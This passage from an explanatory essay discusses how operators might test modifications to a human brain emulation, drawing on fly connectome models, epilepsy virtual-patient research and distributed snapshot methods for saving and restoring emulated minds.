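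Unmodified people change their values too, so the operators must decide how much change to tolerate. Changes small enough to be accepted can still add up. Suppose the operators accept any shift below 0.25 standard deviations, measured against the normal spread among control copies, and each of 20 modifications reduces how much the pianist cares about playing by 0.2. Every modification passes, but together they shift the pianist by 4 standard deviations, further than almost any unmodified copy would go. If the shifts went in random directions, the total would typically be only about 0.9. Operators can catch the larger shift by comparing each new version with copies from the first snapshot as well as with the previous version. Those copies need to have lived through similar years, or the operators can't separate the effects of the modifications from those of experience.

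Staged situations, such as the fake letter from the bank, can show what a copy does when two things it values conflict. That behavior is harder to fake than an answer to a questionnaire. But each situation tests only one conflict, which somebody has to think of beforehand.

Benson-Tilsen raises a more basic worry, that the emulation's values may be wrong before anyone modifies it. He uses "value drift" broadly to mean creating a human-like mind with altered, distorted or alien values, and considers the risk much higher for emulation than for the other methods he reviews. Most of those methods, such as gene editing and brain implants, start with a normal human brain and modify it, while the makers of an emulation have to build the working mind itself.

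He expects the makers to have most trouble with the structures beneath the cortex. He describes these as especially laden with values and more varied in their physiology than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work. The makers would copy as much as they could and fill in the rest by seeing what works. Many details would then come from a process quite unlike the childhood that shapes a person's values. He adds that this process might even favour distorted minds. This could happen because an emulation with an accurate cortex and a crude model of everything below it might talk and reason well enough for its makers to stop there.

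If he is right, control copies can't reveal the distortion, because they start from the same snapshot and share it. A trial could correctly find that a modification left the emulated pianist's values unchanged, even though those values had differed from the biological pianist's from the start.

Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in a few sentences and offers no measurements. It is most persuasive for basic drives such as hunger, fear and attachment, whereas the pianist's love of a particular composer presumably also depends on learned connections in the cortex. The makers could reduce the risk by filling the gaps with whatever best matches the original person, rather than whatever performs best. Relatives and old friends might notice a gross error, but probably not a subtle one.

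### Changing a brain that nobody understands

Shulman suggested judging a copy's motives partly by observing its software, but that requires someone who can interpret what the software is doing. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes two kinds of upload that differ greatly in how easy they would be to interpret. The code of the first would be an enormous list of neurons and their properties and connections. Researchers would make the second only after working out how the brain functions. Its code would resemble a complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensible names such as "value function". Only the learned numbers, which contain the person's experiences, beliefs and desires, would be illegible.

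The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks the first kind is feasible. Brains evolved to process signals robustly, so he expects the physical features that carry signals to be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. If researchers can work out how each kind of cell transforms signals, they can emulate the whole brain without understanding it.

Byrnes doubts this because explaining behaviour from the properties of cells has proved very hard in some cases. For example, when young mammals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a structure beneath the cortex, fire together every few minutes and make the milk flow. Someone who knows this can easily program the pulses, but researchers took decades to derive them from the properties of the cells. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons. A 2008 computer model finally reproduced the pulses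 by having the cells release oxytocin and other signalling chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

Other cases involve slow chemistry. Animals learn to avoid a new food if they become sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they become sick within minutes. Byrnes cites a 2015 study that found two molecular processes in the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after three hours and the other after eight. A researcher who assumes that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the data from such cells baffling. Many receptors start chains of reactions inside the cell that can change almost anything about it, including which genes are active, over almost any length of time. Byrnes also repeats a book's account, which he had not checked, that decades of work have not fully explained how about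 thirty neurons control the stomach of a crab or lobster, even though their wiring diagram is known.

Byrnes also questions whether the route through cells involves less work. He suspects that the brain has about as many types of component as it has circuits, while supporters of that route may assume that a few types make up a great many circuits. The thalamus, for instance, has junctions that join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites. He also doubts that the brain has more than a few thousand functional parts to understand, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify them and the rest of the body.

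He mainly argues that researchers who don't know what a circuit is supposed to do can't tell what their model of it lacks. Until the model reproduces the right behaviour, they have a bad model and don't know how to repair it. A participant in the discussion of davidad's plan similarly feared that endlessly adjusting parameters might produce a very good fit that hides a bad model.

Byrnes imagines an opaque upload that perfectly simulates one intelligent, kind adult but "mostly just breaks" if someone changes random bits. He would welcome one, because people could run it without being able to make it more powerful, but he doesn't think anyone can build it. He expects that if uploads come at all, people will understand how they work. They could then alter the uploads deliberately, for example by giving the cortex ten times as many neurons or replacing the innate drives with a drive to maximise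 a share price. Understanding an upload makes it easier to test, but it also makes more drastic changes possible.

Operators of an opaque emulation could still do better than changing bits at random. They would know roughly which cells belong to which type, so they could strengthen or weaken one class of synapse at a time. If there were 1,000 such classes, trying each in both directions would take 2,000 trials. Trying every pair of classes in all four combinations of directions would take about two million. Trial and error could explore single changes fairly thoroughly, but only a tiny share of the more complicated ones.

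Trial and error can produce useful results without an explanation. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how the drugs worked, but they knew to check that the patient lost consciousness and later regained it. Trial and error finds changes that improve whatever the operators measure, but it doesn't show them what else to measure. Someone who understood the role of the alarm synapses in judging financial risk would have included financial decisions in the tests from the start.

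In a reply to Byrnes, a commenter who had joined a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at a workshop suggested a way to avoid most of the neuroscience: fill a mouse's laboratory with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial network to make a digital mouse behave like the real one. This might produce a good imitation, but the network's parameters need not correspond to synapses or receptors, so operators would find it even harder to make a specific change. Sandberg and Bostrom would call the result a simulation rather than an emulation.

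### Copies that form no lasting memories

The patient H.M. could no longer form lasting new memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. An emulation could have a similar deficit if its makers left out synaptic plasticity. In a discussion of his plan, the researcher davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

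The omission follows from a common argument about which parts of the brain matter. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can't diffuse much further than across a synapse in that time, so all other fast signalling must be electrical. On this view, a model of the synapses and the electrical behaviour of cell membranes should be enough. Benson-Tilsen objected that most of what people care about takes longer than five minutes and may require the slower changes left out of such a model. Another commenter noted that some learning in the worm *C. elegans* happens in protein circuits inside single neurons, which take several hours to adjust. Adding synaptic plasticity alone might therefore not be enough.

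The commenters disagreed about how much a mind without plasticity could do. One imagined uploading a mathematics olympiad medallist just before the exam and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the person. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the learning during months of practice. He thought an upload of the physicist Edward Witten without plasticity would still know a lot of string theory but couldn't write groundbreaking new papers.

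An upload that can't form lasting memories could still pass many of the tests in a typical battery, because recalling a childhood teacher or playing a familiar sonata requires no new ones. But tests on its copies would miss any side effect that works through learning. Suppose an uploaded pianist normally learns caution from the alarm it feels after losing money, and a modification weakens the synapses involved in that alarm. The pianist would then learn a little less from each loss and become careless over the years. If the copies can't form lasting memories, neither the modified copies nor the controls learn from their losses, so the two groups remain alike and the modification looks safe.

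For that emulation, the result may be correct, since the main version can't learn either. But it is dangerous to rely on the result after adding plasticity, or when giving the equivalent drug to a biological patient. To guard against this, operators can first test whether the control copies learn, for example by teaching them a new sonata and asking them to play it a month later. If the copies have forgotten it, or learn much faster than the original pianist did, a long trial provides little evidence about slow side-effects in people.

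### Changes that are safe one at a time

Suppose different teams test twenty modifications, each on an unmodified snapshot, and all twenty are accepted. Nobody has tested any of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs together. If each pair independently had even a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85 percent.

Adding the modifications to one emulation in sequence is safer, because the last trial then includes all 20. But it tests how the last modification interacts with the others only for as long as that trial lasts. If the operators later remove the seventh modification, they may never have tested the other 19 together without it.

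In the fly network, silencing several types of local neuron together had a far larger effect than the results of silencing each type alone suggested. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a human example of a change that is harmful when doubled. One copy of the sickle-cell gene improves resistance to malaria, but two copies cause a potentially fatal anaemia. A trial of one copy of the gene in a region with malaria might look like a clear success.

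Testing changes separately can also lead operators to reject good ones. The human appendix easily becomes infected, and people with genes for a small appendix have a higher risk of appendicitis. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that natural selection may be unable to remove the appendix because each small reduction in its size would be harmful, even if having no appendix would be better. Operators who require every change to pass alone would likewise miss an improvement that depends on several changes if each is harmful by itself.

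The best remedy is to test many combinations in one trial. The operators could make 300 copies and give each copy a 50% chance of receiving each of the 20 modifications. Any given pair would then occur together in about 75 copies, so the trial would cover all 190 pairs. It would also produce nine or ten false alarms at the same one-in-20 threshold as before, and the operators could check these on fresh copies. The method is weaker for larger groups. A given set of five modifications would occur together in only about nine copies, and only about one copy in a million would have all 20.

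### Why evolution has not already made the change

The chance that a change is good after it passes a test depends partly on how likely it was to be good beforehand. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed changes is an improvement without serious hidden harm, and that a test passes 90 percent of these good changes and 10 percent of the rest. Of 10,000 proposed changes, 90 good and 990 bad ones would pass, so a change that passed would have only an 8 percent chance of being good. If 1 in 5 were good to begin with, the chance would be 69 percent.

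Easy improvements to the brain should be rare, because it is the product of a very long process of selection. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore ask anyone who proposes an enhancement, meaning a change that improves some function beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new one, to explain why humans have not already evolved to have it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge.

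Yudkowsky called a similar idea "Algernon's law", after Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgeons make a mouse brilliant and then operate on a man before the mouse begins to decline. The writer Gwern discussed the idea in relation to drugs meant to improve thinking in "The Algernon Argument", which his website dates to 2010. In Benson-Tilsen's version, if intelligence is an evolutionary advantage, then a change that increases it must either have disadvantages or be one that evolution could not have made.

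Bostrom and Sandberg think a proposal can meet the challenge in three ways, one of which is to show that circumstances have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. An emulation runs on electricity, and its size isn't limited by the birth canal, so many changes to it could meet the challenge this way.

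Evolution may also have been unable to produce the change. It could probably never have made silicon chips, and it can get stuck where every small change would be harmful, as with the appendix. Evolution is also slow. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years.

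Finally, people may want something that evolution did not favour. Contraception is the standard example. The pianist may be another, because a strong fear of being watched by hundreds of strangers could have helped its ancestors survive and still be useless in a concert hall.

If none of these explanations fits, Bostrom and colleagues advise people to suspect a large hidden drawback. For example, Bradbury imagined deleting all the mental processes of sleep. An emulation could do without sleep if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so the challenge remains unanswered. Operators who want to try the deletion anyway should run a longer trial than usual and concentrate on abilities that sleep may support, such as memory.

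It isn't clear how strongly the Algernon argument applies to emulations. A commenter under Byrnes's post asked whether it would apply to a company that tried to improve an upload without understanding it, and another suspected that it would not. The answer probably depends on what causes a change's drawbacks. Moving a brain to a computer removes the limits on food and skull size, but a pianist with less fear still has less protection against bad decisions.

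The argument can also favour a change. If the makers of an emulation guessed the strength of a receptor wrongly, correcting the error brings the emulation closer to the brain that evolved.

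## How well today's brain models predict an intervention

Nobody can yet test a change on a copy of a human mind, but researchers have used simpler brain models, all surrogate models in the sense used earlier, to predict what an intervention would do to a living brain, and have then checked those predictions. Most of the predictions are about responses, such as which neurons fire when a mouse sees a picture. Fewer are about the effects of silencing part of a brain, and only the epilepsy research deals with changes meant to last. None of the studies below tested for changes in personality or values.

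### Pictures shown to mice

A model can predict responses to stimuli well and still be useless for predicting the result of surgery. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex of six mice while showing them tens of thousands of natural images. They trained an artificial network on the recordings and tested it on 500 images that they had shown ten times each. A neuron's response varies even when the image doesn't, so they used the repeats to estimate how much of its activity the image explains, and scored the model only on that share. They also excluded about half of the neurons because they responded unreliably to the repeated images, so a good score applies only to the 14,504 more predictable ones.

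*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes such models as digital twins, which neuroscientists can use to develop hypotheses to test in living animals. For example, they can use the model to find the picture that should excite a particular neuron most, then show it to the mouse. This is a harder test than predicting responses to new photographs, because the search may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues also tested their model on kinds of stimulus not used in training (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025).

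These are still predictions about an intact brain. In one of the networks in the minimodel study, the image passes through four layers of filters, and each neuron has its own weights, which turn the filters' output into a prediction of its activity. The modelled neurons don't act on one another, so deleting one would leave the predictions for all the others unchanged, whereas in a living cortex its neighbours would lose an input. The filters don't correspond to particular cells or synapses either.

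### Switching fly neurons on and off

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model that researchers can change one neuron at a time. It contains 127,400 neurons from an adult fruit fly's brain, connected as in the connectome. Each neuron has a voltage v that leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts, and it fires when v reaches −45. Until then,

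dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

where V_rest is the resting value, g is recent input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and T is 20 milliseconds. An incoming spike changes g in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons, upwards if they are excitatory and downwards if they are inhibitory. The team took every value from earlier work except the strength of a single synapse, which it set at 0.275 millivolts.

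The main tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

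Shiu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with results from living flies. In many of the experiments they used optogenetics, a method that uses light to turn genetically altered neurons on or off. The sugar results in the table come from experiments that predate the model, but the team ran the screen of 106 cell types and the water experiments to test the model.

| Prediction | Correct |
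|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten triggers feeding movements | 8 of 10 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types does or doesn't lift the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of five types weakens the response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Silencing each of six types weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing each of five other types doesn't weaken the response to water | 4 of 5 |

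Silencing is closer to a modification than activation is, and 12 of the 16 silencing predictions in the table were correct. The large activation screen had a higher success rate, but most cell types in it had no effect when activated, which made them easy to predict.

The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would lift the proboscis. In living flies, 10 of those 11 did, as did four others that the model had missed. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, which matches the 95 percent accuracy that Futurism reported for motor behaviour. That percentage is less informative than the breakdown, because only 14 cell types lifted the proboscis, and predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 percent.

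A surrogate with this record would be useful for finding promising changes. Its users could test 11 candidates instead of 106 and find 10 of the 14 that work. It would be less useful for ruling out side-effects. It predicted that 95 cell types would have no effect, but four of them did. The experimenters were also watching only one movement, so any of the other 91 might have changed something else about the fly.

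The model was right on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, or 84 percent excluding the screen. Its most impressive success was with taste neurons labelled Ir94e, which earlier research had linked to an attraction to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-taste neurons, couldn't stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Both predictions held when the team offered flies weak and strong sugar solutions.

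The model also failed to predict the effects of two cell types. One, called Phantom, triggers feeding in living flies but not in the model. The team suspects that Phantom normally inhibits a second inhibitory neuron and so releases the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. The other, Usnea, had strong effects in living flies both when activated and when silenced, but the model predicted neither. The team then reduced, in Usnea alone, the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides, which are chemical messengers that can act beyond the synapse. The flies behaved much as they did with Usnea silenced, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Omitting such signals would matter a great deal in a model of a human brain, because many psychiatric drugs act on neuromodulators.

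Even when a model predicts the direction of an effect correctly, it may get the size wrong. Shiu and colleagues thought their model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, so they looked for results across a range of stimulation strengths. Silencing a single neuron generally mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, and they inferred that a stronger signal makes the circuit more redundant. Testing the same lesion only with a strong sugar signal could therefore make it seem harmless. The pianist's operators, who want to reduce dread by half, would need a surrogate that correctly predicts both the size of the effect and the conditions under which it occurs.

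The optogenetic experiments also provide little evidence about lasting changes. The neurons recover when the light goes off, so the fly has little time to adapt. The model couldn't have predicted any adaptation anyway, because its synapses never change.

Later work has extended the range of predictions more than the length of time they cover. Shiu and colleagues mention that another group used their model to identify neurons that regulate walking. A separate model of the fly's visual system, by Lappalainen and colleagues, matched neural recordings across dozens of experiments, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. But The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that such simulations don't always match real cells, and that it is unclear whether their predictions carry over between cell types. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's brain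 and central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. Modellers could use it to test which predictions change when the wiring comes from a different animal.

### The virtual fly and the digital sphinx

Eon Systems announced its uploaded fly in March 2026 with a video of the fly walking, grooming itself and eating. Whether the video is much stronger evidence than a list of predictions about proboscises depends on how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

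Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulated body. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the software reads a few of the descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands towards the body. One type sets the walking speed and two others set the steering. The software passes these commands to controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The company chose some links between firing rates and movements by hand. It also acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

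Damage to this brain model could leave the fly's gait perfect as long as the walking command survived, because the controllers move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. It would tell the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it touches sugar and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body model can also smooth a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step.

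Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. They connected the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. Only the added network learned, and the team thinks a randomly connected network could have worked just as well in place of the worm's brain. In its assessment, the journal called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

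In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might also walk if it were attached to the body the way Eon's model was. He couldn't tell whether Eon's model was better than a random network because the company hadn't published the details. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing, as a control, whether a randomly connected brain can produce the same behaviour. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

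Reshuffling the connections in Minnick and colleagues' fly network made it much worse at finding odours, so the wiring matters to that behaviour in the model. To test whether the model predicts the effect of damage, researchers would also have to make the same lesion in the model and in living flies, then compare how often each finds the odour.

Carboncopies proposes judging an emulation by how well its internal activity matches the original's, both while the animal performs a task and while it doesn't. It would also check whether the emulation carries a particular individual's memories. Operators testing modifications have a further reason to measure internal activity, because a modification may disturb the emulated brain long before behaviour changes, especially if other software corrects the movements.

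### Removing brain tissue to stop seizures

Epilepsy surgery permanently changes the brain, and a few research groups test those changes in a model beforehand. About a third of people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs. Surgeons can remove the tissue where a patient's seizures begin, but *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* (Avigdor, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 50 to 70 percent of operations end the seizures. A model would be valuable if it could predict which operation was likely to work.

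The best-known attempt is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, developed at Aix-Marseille University by Huifang Wang, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how it works. The researchers use one kind of MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and another to estimate how strongly the regions connect. The model represents each region with the same small set of equations, which can switch between normal activity and a seizure. The researchers then adjust the parameters until the model reproduces seizures recorded by electrodes inside the patient's brain. The adjusted parameters indicate which regions are likely to start seizures. The model is much coarser than the fly models because its smallest part is a whole region, but it is fitted to an individual.

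The team tested the model on the records of 53 patients. Its precision was 0.6, meaning that clinicians had also identified about six in ten of the regions it identified. Clinicians may have missed some of the rest, given how often surgery fails. The outcomes of the 25 patients who had surgery provide a separate check. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that in patients who still had seizures, an average of 41 percent of the regions the model identified counted as false positives, a larger share than in patients whose seizures had stopped. Some of these regions may have been causing seizures, and the surgeons may have left them in place.

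That would support the model, but another explanation is possible. Some patients' seizures may involve more of the brain or be harder to record. These patients would be harder to cure and to model, so the model could make more mistakes about them even if it identified nothing the surgeons missed. With only 25 operations, it is difficult to tell these explanations apart.

Identifying the right region is also not enough to predict what will happen after its removal. *Optimization of epilepsy surgery through virtual resections on individual structural brain networks* notes that removing tissue in one place can affect distant parts of the network in ways that its location alone doesn't predict. Over time, seizures may also start from a new place in the remaining network. A direct test of virtual surgery would remove from the model exactly what the surgeon plans to remove, record whether the model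 still has seizures, and compare that with what happens to the patient over the following years.

Researchers have also tried to get around the uncertainty about where seizures begin. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 virtual patients created using data from 30 real ones. Because the researchers choose where a virtual patient's seizures begin, they can check whether a method finds the right place. A method that passes this test may still fail on real brains that behave differently from the model.

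Some research has also considered side-effects. In some patients, seizures begin in areas that surgeons can't remove without risking serious neurological harm. An, Bartolomei and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization of surgical intervention outside the epileptogenic zone*, used a simulated network of brain regions to look for other regions and nerve tracts whose removal might stop the seizures from spreading, with minimal effect on normal brain function. Such a network doesn't contain a person's memories or attachments, so it can't show whether an operation would damage them.

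A large clinical trial called EPINOV should provide better evidence on whether the Virtual Epileptic Patient is useful. The trial is a randomised comparison of surgery planned with and without the software, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, a copy of the registry entry. Physics World reported that it was recruiting 356 patients at 11 French centres. Jirsa later told MedicalExpo that the team had finished enrolling and treating patients but was waiting for the year of follow-up needed to count someone as free of seizures. He presented first insights at a meeting in December 2025, according to EBRAINS's *Medicine, AI, Simulation*, but the investigators do not appear to have published outcome figures.

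The trial may miss a modest benefit. If the two groups are equal in size and about half the patients would become seizure-free anyway, a difference of up to about 10 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The trial also measures whether the software's advice helps surgeons, who can ignore it. It could succeed even if many of the model's individual predictions are wrong, or fail because surgeons don't follow good ones.

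EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* reports that, at the same meeting, Wang presented a patient whose seizures, according to the model, could have been stopped by removing less tissue. Nobody can check this, because the surgeons can't put the tissue back and try the smaller operation. Operators of an emulation could try both operations on copies from the same snapshot.

### What to expect of a human emulation

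The fly results suggest that a surrogate model could help the operators of a human emulation decide which modifications to try on copies. Even a model with very simple neurons, connected in the right way, can predict the direction of many immediate effects, including a few that surprised specialists. This has worked best in short circuits from a sense organ to a movement. It would be much harder to predict how weakening the pianist's alarm synapses would affect its handling of money two years later.

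The fly model's 91 percent accuracy is not a reason to expect the same of such predictions, because the percentage depends on the questions as well as the model. If Shiu and colleagues had also tested 100 cell types that have nothing to do with feeding, the model would probably have scored higher without being any better. For slow changes in a person's character, there is no list of tested predictions from which to calculate a percentage.

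Errors in today's models are also no reason to distrust tests on copies of an existing emulation, because the copies share whatever errors the emulation has. Errors do matter if someone claims that a biological patient, or the original person, would respond to a modification as the emulation did.

Such a claim would be hard to check even with an excellent emulation. If its makers had to preserve and slice the brain to map it, they couldn't make the same change to the original person afterwards. Fly researchers have the same problem, so Shiu and colleagues tested predictions from one fly's wiring on other flies. This works fairly well because the circuits for feeding and grooming are similar from fly to fly. People also share many circuits, but they don't share the memories and habits that a modification might damage.

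The makers could start with injuries whose effects doctors already know. If they removed the parts of the temporal lobes that H.M. lost from a copy of a healthy person's emulation, the copy should stop forming lasting new memories but keep many of its old ones. They could also test the known effects of drugs and strokes, preferably ones that nobody had used to adjust the emulation. Failing these tests would make the emulation a poor guide to human patients, while passing would justify more trust in it for similar injuries and drugs. But no patient has ever had a single class of synapse weakened throughout the brain, so the makers would have no human case to compare with a change like the pianist's.

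## Saving a version and restoring it

Some harmful modifications will pass every test the operators think of and reach the main version. The operators can then restore a snapshot. How much this helps depends on what the snapshot contains, how long they have kept it, and how much the mind has learned since it was saved.

### What a snapshot has to contain

A snapshot would consist mostly of the wiring and the strength of each synapse, which store long-term memories and skills. As with the fly network, it would also need to record the neurons' current activity, including spikes that have left one neuron but not yet reached the next. Some simulation programs hold these spikes in a queue, and a copy without the queue would lose them.

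Slow chemical variables, which change over minutes or days, are easier to forget. Sotala describes a use of snapshots, suggested by Shulman, that depends on these variables. The operators would copy an upload while it was rested and motivated, then delete it whenever it tired and start again from the snapshot. If the snapshot left out the chemistry of fatigue, nobody could tell how rested the restarted mind would be.

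The snapshot should also include the simulated body and its surroundings. If the operators save the pianist in the middle of a phrase and restart it lying in bed, its next commands will go to arms in the wrong position. They could avoid most of this trouble by taking snapshots while the pianist sleeps.

Programs usually calculate each "random" number from a stored value. If the snapshot includes that value, the restarted emulation will repeat the same chance events. Otherwise, the details of its activity will soon differ, as they did when Nolte and colleagues restarted their model of rat cortex with new random numbers. These differences would hardly matter to the pianist, but the operators need the stored value to check the snapshot.

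They also need the exact version of the software, because another program can interpret the same numbers differently. Converting an old snapshot to run on new software is also a change, so they should try it on a copy first.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a faithful emulation needs glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, ion concentrations and several other details. This uncertainty matters a great deal when building an emulation but much less when saving one, because a snapshot is complete if it includes everything the software uses to calculate the next step, even if the emulation leaves out some of those details.

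### Recording every part at the same moment

A human emulation would probably run on thousands of processors that send each other spikes. If the processors save their parts of the brain at different moments, the saved parts may not fit together. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare the problem to photographing a sky that is full of migrating birds and too wide for one picture. Several photographers have to piece their pictures together, but they can't take them all at the same instant or make the birds keep still.

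In their simplest example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. Suppose someone records the sender while it has the token, then records the channel between the two processes while the token is in transit. The combined record shows two tokens. If someone instead records the channel before the token leaves and the sender afterwards, the record shows none. Neither state could occur in the real system.

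In an emulation, the token could be a spike, which would arrive twice after a restart or not at all. One such error would do no more harm than ordinary random variation, but larger mismatches could damage memories. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) mentions that long-term memories form first in the hippocampus and gradually consolidate in the cortex. Suppose one file in the pianist's March snapshot is damaged, and the operators replace it with the same file from January. If the file stores the hippocampus, the pianist might end up with some memories in both places, but if it stores the cortex, the pianist might lose those memories altogether.

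The easiest solution is to pause the emulation. In the university lecture *Global States*, Blanton (2026) explains that laptop hibernation and database checkpoints both need a "logically instantaneous" state. If an emulation advances in fixed time steps, the operators can stop every processor after the same step and take as long as they need to copy everything. The emulated mind would not notice the pause unless it looked at an outside clock, but anyone talking to it would, because writing 2 petabytes at one terabyte per second takes 33 minutes.

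Chandy and Lamport's method avoids the pause. One processor records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. When another processor receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel that marker came through as empty, and sends markers in the same way. It then saves the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until that channel's marker arrives. These saved messages are the ones that were in transit. The method requires each channel to deliver messages in the order they were sent.

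The resulting snapshot may show a state that the brain was never in at any one moment. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) accepts such a state if it could have occurred in a correct run. It would probably be acceptable for a mind too, since the recordings would be only a fraction of a second apart.

### Checking a restored copy

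The operators can use a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, to tell whether a snapshot has changed since they saved it. But they can't use it to tell whether the snapshot was complete when they saved it.

Replaying part of the emulation's life is a much stronger check. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that a process always produces the same output if it starts from the same state and meets the same unpredictable events at the same points. The operators would therefore log everything unpredictable that reaches the emulation, such as what its friends say to it. They could then start a copy from Monday's snapshot, feed it Monday's log and check that the result matches Tuesday's snapshot bit for bit, as it should.

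Chaos makes control copies hard to compare, but it helps reveal omissions from a snapshot. If the snapshot leaves out anything that affects even one spike, the copy will soon diverge noticeably from the original. A one-day replay could still miss a slow variable that affects no spikes for a week, so some replays should run longer.

Bit-for-bit agreement also requires the processors to do their arithmetic in the same order each time, because the order affects how results are rounded. Enforcing this may slow the emulation down. Without a fixed order, the operators would have to restart several copies and check that their scores fall within the normal spread, as they do in a trial.

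The log also lets a system recreate a state that it never saved, by starting from the last snapshot and replaying what followed. If the operators take a snapshot each midnight and edit the pianist at 15:10, they can later recover the pianist as it was at 15:09. At 100 times human speed, the replay would take about nine minutes.

### How large a snapshot would be

Suppose an emulation has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and the snapshot uses 10 bytes for each. Its size is then

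2 × 10¹⁴ × 10 bytes = 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2 petabytes.

Five of each synapse's ten bytes could identify the neuron that receives the signal, since numbering 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits. The other five could hold the synapse's strength and chemical state. If the model neurons are simple enough to need only eight bytes each, storing their current activity adds less than a terabyte.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated how much memory a running emulation would need, which should be roughly the size of a complete snapshot.

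| Level of detail | What the emulation stores | Size in petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes | 8 |
| Electrical behaviour of parts of cells | 10¹⁶ variables at 1 byte | 10 |
| Metabolites | 10¹⁸ variables at 1 byte | 1,000 |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ variables at 1 byte | 10,000 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ variables at 1 byte | 100,000 |

The 2 petabytes above is a quarter of the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, mainly because it is based on a fifth as many synapses. The uncertainty about chemistry matters much more. If a faithful emulation has to track a hundred metabolites in every part of every cell, its snapshots will be 500 times as large as in the example.

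At 2 petabytes each, daily snapshots would fill 730 petabytes in a year. The operators could save most of this space by storing one full snapshot and then only the differences. Suppose 1 percent of the synapses change each day. Each entry needs 6 bytes to identify the synapse and 5 for its new values, so a day's changes take up

2 × 10¹² × 11 bytes = 22 terabytes.

A full snapshot and a year of differences would then come to about 10 petabytes.

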